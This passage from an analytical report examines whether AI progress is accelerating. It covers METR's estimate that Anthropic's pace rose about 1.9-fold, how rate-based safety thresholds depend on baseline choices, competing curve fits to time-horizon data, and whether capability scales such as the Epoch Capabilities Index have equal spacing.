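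METR therefore bases its expectation of further acceleration on the causes of the speed-up, not on the measured trend. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR heard of early signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. METR also thinks that other causes mattered in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in Naam's summary, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and leave open how much of it came from AI. The two accounts overlap, because a company can raise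 its spending without speeding up the growth of training compute, for example by hiring, running more experiments or paying for more AI assistance. Money spent on AI assistance could count as spending in one account and as AI in the other. If spending is the main cause, the faster pace will last only as long as budgets keep growing, whereas improvements from AI could lead to further improvements.

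METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. thezvi goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation requires the pace of progress to keep rising, while the benchmark series so far establishes only that the pace is faster than before.

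### Safety rules that depend on a rate

Most safety thresholds for AI concern a level of capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A few concern the rate of progress, because protective measures take time to develop and a company that suddenly makes two years of progress in one has half as long to prepare for each new capability. A rule about full automation of research would not cover this, because the rate of progress could double while people were still in charge. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

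As Naam describes it, Anthropic reaches its threshold when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

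METR estimates the ratio at 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true ratio could plausibly be on either side of the threshold of 2. If we treat the interval as a lopsided bell curve centred on 1.9, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%. METR's broader judgement is centred on 2. The evidence that progress has accelerated is therefore good, but the evidence on whether the acceleration has reached the required size is almost evenly balanced.

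The ratio of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its own past, whatever the cause, while the criterion concerns only the part of the speedup that AI causes. Suppose the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. With the same 80% share, the overall ratio would have to reach 2.67 before AI alone had doubled the pace. A ratio of 2.67 is inside METR's interval but near its upper end, and the chance that the true ratio is higher is only about 4%.

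The estimate also needs a correction in the other direction, because Anthropic's staff had some help from AI during the baseline period. If that help made progress 10% faster, AI's contribution in the example rises from 1.67 to 1.83. A rule defined only as "doubling" leaves these choices to whoever applies it, and reasonable choices can change the answer from "probably not" to "quite possibly".

A rule also has to specify how much evidence is required. If a company must act once the upper end of the interval passes 2, METR's result is already sufficient. If it must act only when the lower end does, waiting for more models may not help, because new scores make the estimate of the later rate more precise but not that of the baseline rate. In the invented series, the baseline rate is uncertain by about 8%, so even if the later rate were known perfectly, the lower end would not pass 2 until the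 estimated ratio reached about 2.3. Reducing that margin would require better tests of the old models.

The last choice is whether the baseline stays fixed. Refitting it each year to the latest data can prevent the rule from ever taking effect. The table applies three versions of a rule that requires action at a ratio of 2 to a hypothetical company whose yearly progress grows by 25% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to year 1 | Ratio to the average of all earlier years | Ratio to the average of the previous two years |
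|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | | | |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 2.44 | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 24.4 | 3.05 | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 30.5 | 3.81 | 2.03 | 1.39 |

With a fixed baseline, the company crosses the threshold in year 5. If the baseline is the average of all earlier years, it crosses in year 7. If the baseline covers only the previous two years, it never crosses, because each year's faster progress raises the baseline for the next. This is so even though by year 7 the company is making almost four times as much progress a year as at the start. To reach a ratio of 2 with the two-year baseline, yearly progress would have to grow by about 62% every year. Even a sudden doubling would raise the ratio only briefly, since after two years the doubled pace would be the new baseline.

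A company should keep the dates of its baseline period fixed, but update the baseline rate when it retests old models on better benchmarks or when a correction changes their measured horizons, as METR's correction of its regularisation mistake did in March 2026. Fixed dates do make anything unusual about those months a permanent part of the baseline. If Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was unusually slow, a rule with that baseline would trigger action too early.

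## The view that the data cannot tell the trajectories apart

A series of time horizons can determine the past growth rate fairly well without showing whether the curve is straight, bending upwards or about to flatten. A slight bend is hard to see within the data, but its effect grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. In the invented series of 16 models over four years, the standard error of a quadratic term is about 0.1 doublings per year squared. A curve with a quadratic term twice that size is about half a doubling away from the straight line at the end of the data, which is no more than the scatter of a single score. Four years later the two are about seven doublings apart, so their horizons differ by a factor of roughly 130.

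### Four curves through METR's results

Jonas Moss demonstrated the problem on METR's own data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Instead of estimating the horizons first and the trend afterwards, as METR does, Moss estimated everything together in one item response model:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), with b = b₀ + k · log t + e and θ = f(d) + u

Here p is the probability that an AI model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time t, with a random term e added because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ability follows a curve f over the release date d, with a random term u added because models released on the same day are not equally good.

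Moss kept all of this fixed and changed only the curve f. A linear f means a constant doubling time, and a quadratic one allows the doubling time to shorten steadily. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about equally well. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ widely:

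| Shape of f | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) | Average doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) | 2.4 months |
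| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | |

The last column follows from the two central dates. The linear and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart.

Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, METR's doubling time of 131 days gives September 2027 as the date for reaching 167 hours. Moss's linear date is a year later. The two doubling times are practically the same, so the gap must come from the starting level or from how many hours count as a month. The gap doesn't affect the comparison between the four shapes.

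Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact. ErnestScribbler's later analysis suggests that this affects the growth rate less than the horizons. Neither analysis removes the disagreement between the curves.

The data do rule out some possibilities. When Moss let the power law bend either way, it bent upwards, so within that family the data don't support growth slower than exponential. This result doesn't rule out the saturating curve, which can rise steeply until shortly before its ceiling.

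### What leave-one-out scoring tests

Moss compared the curves by leave-one-out scoring, which hides one result, fits the model to all the others, and checks how much probability the model gave to the hidden result. If the model gave a success an 80% chance and the attempt succeeded, the score for that result is log 0.8, or −0.22. At 50%, it would be −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every result, usually by an approximation that avoids refitting, and adds up the scores. Each result is hidden because a flexible curve can otherwise score well by fitting the data it is supposed to predict.

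The best and worst of the four curves differed by about 6 points in total. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, so 14 models would produce roughly 3,000 results, which makes the difference about 0.002 points per result. This is equivalent to giving the correct outcome a probability of 80.15% instead of 80%.

However, the standard form of this test hides one model's result on one task, which makes it a weak test of trajectories. The model's results on the other 227 tasks determine its ability quite well, and the random term u lets that ability fall above or below the curve. The shape of f therefore has little effect on the prediction. Four curves could get nearly equal scores even if one of them were much better at predicting future models. A stronger test would hide all of a model's results, or all the models after a certain date.

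The small number of models would still limit such a test. Thomas Kwa suggested in reply to Moss that data back to GPT-2 would favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss then fitted the curves to all of METR's models, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. A single smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible kink at the models that preceded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moss did not try a line with a bend there, although such a line looked like a better fit to METR's original chart.

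Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible values with a probability for each, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. Moss's posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior.

Suppose the logarithm of the horizon follows a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀, and rises by eight doublings in three years of data. One curve has its singularity seven years after the last model and another seventeen years after. If the curves match at the start and end of the data, they never differ by more than 0.4 doublings in between. With scatter of half a doubling, a dozen or so scores can hardly favour either date, so the analyst's initial opinion determines the estimated date, which is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. The result is equally weak evidence against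 a singularity.

### The S-curve hypothesis

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion from results on METR's older suite. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated its inflection point at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve but placed its inflection point far in the future.

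Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scale used to fit the curves. Kwa and colleagues fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, so missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds more to the total than overstating GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes fivefold. Their curve therefore depends mostly on the newest handful of models and very little on the years of exponential growth before them.

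Later models can test the S-curve, because its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so a curve with its inflection point near that value in June levels off at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. That figure is from TH1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about six hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper edge of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. These estimates are noisy, but together they are strong evidence against a ceiling of four or even six hours.

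Ge and colleagues also proposed a version with two S-curves, which these results don't refute. It multiplies a model's base capability by a factor for reasoning. The base curve has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026, and their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off. They prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflections keeps growing until the last inflection. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore look like one continuous exponential.

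The statistical case for this version is weak. Its mean squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 when the researchers replaced both S-curves with exponentials. But METR's plain exponential, which had an error of 340, is the same double exponential with the contribution of reasoning set to zero. The double exponential should fit at least as well, yet its error was about eight times as large because the researchers had fitted it to task results rather than to the horizons used for scoring. The scores therefore partly reflect the fitting method, and Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

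Evidence since July 2026 does not look like a plateau. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's study of Anthropic included models whose training ended as late as October, and still found index scores growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The index is not measured in hours and the study covers one company, so time horizons could still be rising more slowly elsewhere. A defender of the two-curve model could also say that a third technology has arrived. That may be true, but if defenders can add a curve whenever growth continues, they can predict a plateau only if they know that no further breakthrough is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

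Growth could also slow without stopping. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power, because a developer can increase a small budget item tenfold much more easily than a large one. On a logarithmic chart, this slowdown would appear as a steep line followed by a flatter one, which is not among Moss's four shapes.

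### The argument that growth must become superexponential

The main theoretical argument for an upward bend concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Such a system should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, the doubling time must shorten before then. METR calls this a good argument in its January note on the limitations of time horizons.

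The forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes superexponential growth of this kind. In a simplified version, the first doubling takes d months and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − r) months. In the table, the starting horizon is 12 hours, the first doubling takes four months, and a year of work is 2,000 hours.

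| Each doubling takes | Three doublings | One year of work | 125 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 12.0 months | 30 months | 57 months | Never |
| 5% less time | 11.4 months | 25 months | 42 months | 80 months |
| 10% less time | 10.8 months | 22 months | 31 months | 40 months |

After about a year, the three cases are about five weeks apart, which is well within the error in a single horizon estimate. But the difference between them determines whether the horizon ever becomes infinite. METR makes the same objection to the real model. The model's parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes is based on little data, yet changing it can move the predicted arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human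 software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The argument also doesn't imply when the bend would start. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach months or years and only then speed up, so steady growth now isn't evidence against the argument. A short run of faster doublings wouldn't confirm it either, because a one-time increase in the growth rate would look the same.

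In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra gives a reason why the bend might come fairly soon. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project for one person usually has parts that others could do separately. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any size, with some copies assigning work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project so well that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The mechanism is plausible, but evidence for it would have to come from tasks much longer than those in TH1.1.

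The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that the more ordinary parameters can also move the forecast a long way. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks this milestone requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his date from early 2032 to mid-2030, which is still two years later than Kokotajlo's, although his estimate of the doubling time, 4.5 months, is only half a month longer.

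### A forecast overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest reported horizon, just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound, but probably actually around 40 hours.

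On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, and a correction in March reduced this to about 12. By 5 March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She also calculated what different growth rates would have predicted in January. The doubling time of 212 days from 2019 to 2025 gave 16 hours. The doubling time of 118 days since 2024 gave 43 hours, and that of about 3.5 months in 2025 alone gave 54. She concluded that she should probably have relied on growth over the last year rather than the last seven.

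The new model was weaker evidence about the growth rate than it seemed. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, METR's three doubling times predict these horizons:

| Doubling time | When Claude Opus 4.6 came out | End of 2026, if its horizon was 12 hours | End of 2026, if it was 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 7.0 hours | 38 hours | 17 hours |
| 130.8 days | 8.0 hours | 69 hours | 30 hours |
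| 88.6 days | 9.7 hours | 160 hours | 70 hours |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions in the first column. Only two and a half months had passed since Claude Opus 4.5, too little time for the different growth rates to produce clearly different predictions. The two models' central estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but one lucky score could produce that, so Lee left open whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

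One high score can still justify a large change in a forecast, because it raises the starting level. If the horizon was 12 hours in February, even the slowest rate leads to 38 hours by December, close to Cotra's 80th percentile. Reaching 100 hours would require a doubling every 107 days, which is slower than METR's estimate since 2024. Her revision therefore did not require a new acceleration. But if the horizon was only 5.3 hours, her original median of 24 hours would still have been reasonable.

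Cotra had other evidence that the level was high, which didn't depend on a fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one of its six or so attempts, and four of them every time. The later result for Claude Mythos Preview also makes it less likely that the February estimate was just luck. But METR could hardly measure beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks, so this result provided a rough minimum for the level and very little information about the rate.

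Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. She predicted a top score of 169 by adding one year of growth, at 15.5 points, to Gemini 3 Pro's 154. Epoch AI's later trend line gives about 170 for the start of 2027. The two series together don't show whether time horizons grew faster in early 2026 while the index kept its pace, or whether Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, which had a wide uncertainty range, was high partly by chance.

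### Why Epoch AI could reject a straight line

In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, a single straight line predicted worse than curves with acceleration, which seems to contradict Moss. The two analyses differ in scoring, the curves they include and the period they cover.

Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted later scores. In this test, a line that is too flat accumulates errors with every new record. In leave-one-out scoring, the same flaw barely affects the result, because a model's other results largely correct for a bad trend line. The forecasting test is therefore better suited to questions about trajectories, although Epoch AI had few records to run it on.

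Epoch AI's best curve across its three accelerating measures had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and Moss never tried a curve like that. Moss's four curves are all smooth, so none can jump or change slope suddenly. Comparing them can't show how much better a curve with a break would have done.

The periods covered may explain the rest of the difference. Moss noted that the kink in METR's series falls roughly where the TH1.1 data begin. If progress sped up once, in 2024, then most of Moss's models come from the faster period and a straight line fits them well, while Epoch AI's series include more of the slower period and a single line fits them badly. Both results are also compatible with growth that is still speeding up, since several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well as the separate lines in Epoch AI's test, and Moss's quadratic did about as well as the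 straight line.

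## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

The same models and test results can produce a straight trend on one scale and a curved one on another. Saying that progress has sped up means comparing an earlier gain, low on the scale, with a later one higher up. This comparison assumes that equal steps mean equal progress at both points, which is hard to check because capability can only be measured with the tests themselves.

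### Shifting, stretching and bending a scale

Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of 10 minutes in the first year, then 30, 60 and 100 minutes in the next three. The table shows these four time horizons on three scales.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Last gain divided by first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Seconds above 10 minutes | 0 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 5,400 | 2.00 |
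| Base-2 logarithm of minutes | 3.32 | 4.91 | 5.91 | 6.64 | 0.46 |

In minutes, the yearly gains are 20, 30 and 40, so the pace doubles. It still doubles if we switch to seconds, which multiplies every score by 60, or count from 10 minutes, which subtracts 10 from every score. In general, if every score y becomes m × y + c, the constant c cancels when we subtract one score from another to find a gain, and the factor m cancels when we divide one gain by another.

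On a logarithmic scale, the yearly gains are 1.58, 1.00 and 0.74 doublings, so the pace falls by more than half. It is also correct to say that progress is speeding up, because the model gains more minutes each year than the year before, though a smaller percentage.

Rescaling the scores while keeping them in order can produce almost any pattern of progress. Relabeling the four scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, makes progress look perfectly steady. Some comparisons still hold. If one company took eight months to get from 30 minutes to 60 and another took twelve, the first was faster over that stretch on every scale that keeps the scores in order. But comparing the pace between 10 and 30 minutes with the pace between 60 and 100 requires an *interval scale*, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts.

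METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic therefore depends on how much progress each AECI point represents. If a point near the top of the scale represented only three-quarters as much progress as a point lower down, the ratio would be about 1.4.

### The spacing of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula behind the ECI uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same number, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale and about 150 on the published index, but the choice of scale doesn't affect a ratio of slopes such as their 1.95.

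The spacing on the scale comes from the assumed S-shaped curve. Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark with a slope of 1 goes from 27% to 50% in one year and from 50% to 88% in the next. On the logistic curve, these scores correspond to capabilities of −1, 0 and 2, so the pace doubles. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, the gains would be 23 and 38 points, and the second year's pace would be only 1.65 times the first's.

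Ho and colleagues also fitted their data with a straight line cut off at both ends. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it did about as well as the logistic curve, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864. Lewis grants that the choice of curve hardly affects the broad trend, because the index combines many benchmarks. A more important assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can rank the models but can't determine the distances between them.

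People's impressions don't confirm the distances on the scale either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances depend largely on the statistical model, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

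### Minutes of human time

METR's chart involves a similar assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, to convert human time into difficulty. They found that the assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Statistical models with this curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than those with a straight line, on all 12 accuracy measures.

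A model with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks that take people anywhere from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The study includes no calculation of how this affects doubling times. Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units inside it (an invented figure), while the ability of the best models rises by a steady 2 units a year. The horizon then doubles every 183 days until it reaches 2 minutes, every 37 days until it reaches 30 minutes, and every 183 days after that. It crosses the flat stretch in under five months, instead of the almost two years it would take at the slower rate. An analyst who measured from one minute to one hour would calculate a doubling time of 86 days, less than half the 183 days found outside the flat stretch, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

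This probably explains little of the speed-up in METR's published figures. METR's method assumes a straight line and uses each model's results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in the middle has a limited effect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the rescaled values nearly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability rather than a true time horizon. If so, METR's doubling times are roughly growth rates of ability, but the labels in minutes are wrong in the middle of the chart.

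The corrections are largest for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve give nearly the same result. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in the current suite. If another flat or steep stretch lies beyond 30 hours, horizon growth could speed up or slow down there even if models kept improving at the same pace.

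### Success rates and task lengths

A doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied this on a much wider range of work than METR's. They took 6,648 tasks, all at least partly text-based, from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of each. They had 41 language models respond to the examples and asked people experienced in the job to rate the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. These workers gave more than 60,000 ratings and reported how long each example would take a person.

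Task length made surprisingly little difference. A task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. When the researchers ran a similar analysis on METR's data, the curve of success rate against task length was four times as steep. They compare a steep curve to a crashing wave, because models go quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at tasks of a given length. They compare a flat one to a rising tide, because success improves gradually at all lengths.

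Leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. According to the fitted curves, failure rates were halving every 2.19 to 2.76 years, depending on task length, but the length of task that models could do at a given success rate was doubling every 2.7 months.

The formula shows how both can be true. The researchers modelled the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, as

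α + δR + β · log₁₀ T

where R is the model's release date in years and T is the length of the task. Doubling T lowers the log-odds by 0.30 · |β|, and a year of progress raises them by δ. The doubling time in years is therefore

0.30 · |β| / δ

A flatter curve has a smaller |β|, which gives a shorter doubling time even if the answers improve no faster. With the measured slope of −0.27, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by about 2 percentage points. With the slope of METR's data, −1.08, it lowers it by about 8. If the curve for the workers' tasks had been as steep as METR's and success rates had improved just as fast, the doubling time would have been almost 11 months.

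Mertens and colleagues point out that when the curve of success rate against task length is almost flat, a tiny upward shift would give an extremely short doubling time for the time horizon with virtually no additional automation. They therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Success hardly depends on task length in those groups, so a time horizon has little meaning there.

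Progress on a stricter standard can look faster by one measure and slower by the other. When the researchers counted only responses better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell from 2.7 months to 1.6, but the halving time of the failure rate rose to between 3.16 and 4.51 years. The halving time rose partly because so few responses met the higher standard, and cutting failures from 70% to 35% takes a proportionally larger rise in the odds of success than cutting them from 30% to 15%.

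The workers' time estimates may contain errors, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, which they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still make the doubling time look too short. If the true curve were twice as steep, the doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 2.7, while the measured improvement in success rates would stay about the same.

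### A horizon measured against people

The growth rate also changes if the horizon is defined as the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months in data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both exponential trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

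The difference comes from the way the two success curves cross. If x is the base-2 logarithm of task length, and the log-odds of success are a − bx for the model and c − dx for people, the curves meet at

x = (a − c) / (b − d)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, not much longer than the 98 minutes for the people METR tested. But it was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about four and a half hours.

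As a model's curve becomes almost as flat as the human one, b − d approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. Suppose a − c stays at 2 while b − d falls in equal steps from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Then x rises from 5 to 6.7, 10 and 20, so three equal improvements in the slope add 1.7, 3.3 and 10 doublings to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon was hundreds of billions of minutes because its slope of 0.40 was so close to the human slope of 0.38.

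The choice of measure also affects whether growth seems to be accelerating. The post compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Under a standard criterion for comparing the two, the exponential was favoured 55% to 45% for the 50% horizon, while the hyperbola was favoured with 99% for the human-relative horizon. These results depend on which early models the analyst includes, as the post acknowledges. Even if they hold up, they don't reveal an acceleration that METR missed, because the human-relative horizon accelerates even when the slope improves steadily.

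METR's human curve, extended far beyond the tasks people attempted, gives a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks, so requiring 50% from an AI system would be a strange definition of human level. The human-relative horizon is therefore still useful, though better suited to estimating when models will match people than to measuring how fast they are improving. Even that estimate needs better human data, since METR doubts that its participants had enough incentive to finish the long tasks.

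### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Lewis takes these disagreements as a sign that there is no correct scale. A score measures performance on a test, and the test is only a rough guide to what people mean by capability. Ranking models can work even if scores loosely reflect test performance and test performance loosely reflects capability, but comparing the sizes of two gains requires both relationships to be almost exact. How much a gain is worth also depends on the use. In an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be nearly all that matters, while in scientific discovery even a low success rate could be transformative.

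Measuring progress in plain minutes gives results that few people would accept. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 was 719. If each extra minute were an equal amount of capability, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Claude Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this, and Lewis offers a reason to prefer it. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in minutes. The exponential growth would then be a fact about how people work rather than about AI. But one could also argue that time is what matters, because employers pay by the hour, and no test result can decide between these views.

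The usual reply is that scales built in different ways agree. The capability score of Ho and colleagues doesn't use human times, yet it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's horizon. They also note that the two sped up by similar amounts in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had raised the possibility that the horizon's doubling time shortened from seven months to four. That would make growth 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the speed-up Ho and colleagues estimate. If the speed-up were an artifact of METR's human times, it would be odd to find nearly the same one in a score that doesn't use them.

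A high correlation is weaker support than it seems, because any two measures that rise together will correlate. Lewis calculates that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which contains no information about the distances between them. Agreement on the size of a speed-up is a better test, and the results are mixed. Epoch AI's later fits gave a speed-up of 85% for the ECI but only 40% for time horizons.

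Lewis also proposes how both scales could have become distorted at the same time. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as reasoning models did, and they may have tilted the ECI towards what the new models did best. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar break between its very short tasks and its longer ones. Models reach the longer tasks at a total score of about 25%, which is also about where their progress speeds up. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, constant improvement would produce a steeper line from that point.

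This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't favour it over a real acceleration. The ECI already estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, so steeper tests alone needn't distort it. Lewis accepts that the same pattern would appear if the statistical model had properly corrected for the steeper tests. WeirdML showed no speed-up, which fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, but that result also fits Epoch AI's explanations.

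Agreement between the scales is therefore still evidence, though weaker than two independent confirmations would be. The speed-up that Ho and colleagues measured would disappear if a step on their scale after April 2024 represented only about half as much progress as a step before it. Lewis concedes that some scales are clearly worse than others, and that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, its 250th power. A tenfold acceleration would appear on any reasonable scale, but a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 might not.

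### What would settle the matter

Lewis's explanation of the 2024 bend is the easiest part to test. Researchers could run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty and separates models equally sharply at every level. If the bend remained, new benchmarks could not have caused it. The set would also give the scale a natural spacing, because each equal step in ability would multiply the odds of success on every task by the same factor. But it would be hard to build, and the equal steps would apply only to similar tasks.

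As a check on longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting AI difficulty against human time whenever a suite grows. If the curve stays straight and steep, a doubling from 40 hours to 80 is comparable to one from 4 hours to 8. If it flattens, analysts should not combine the two doublings in one doubling time.

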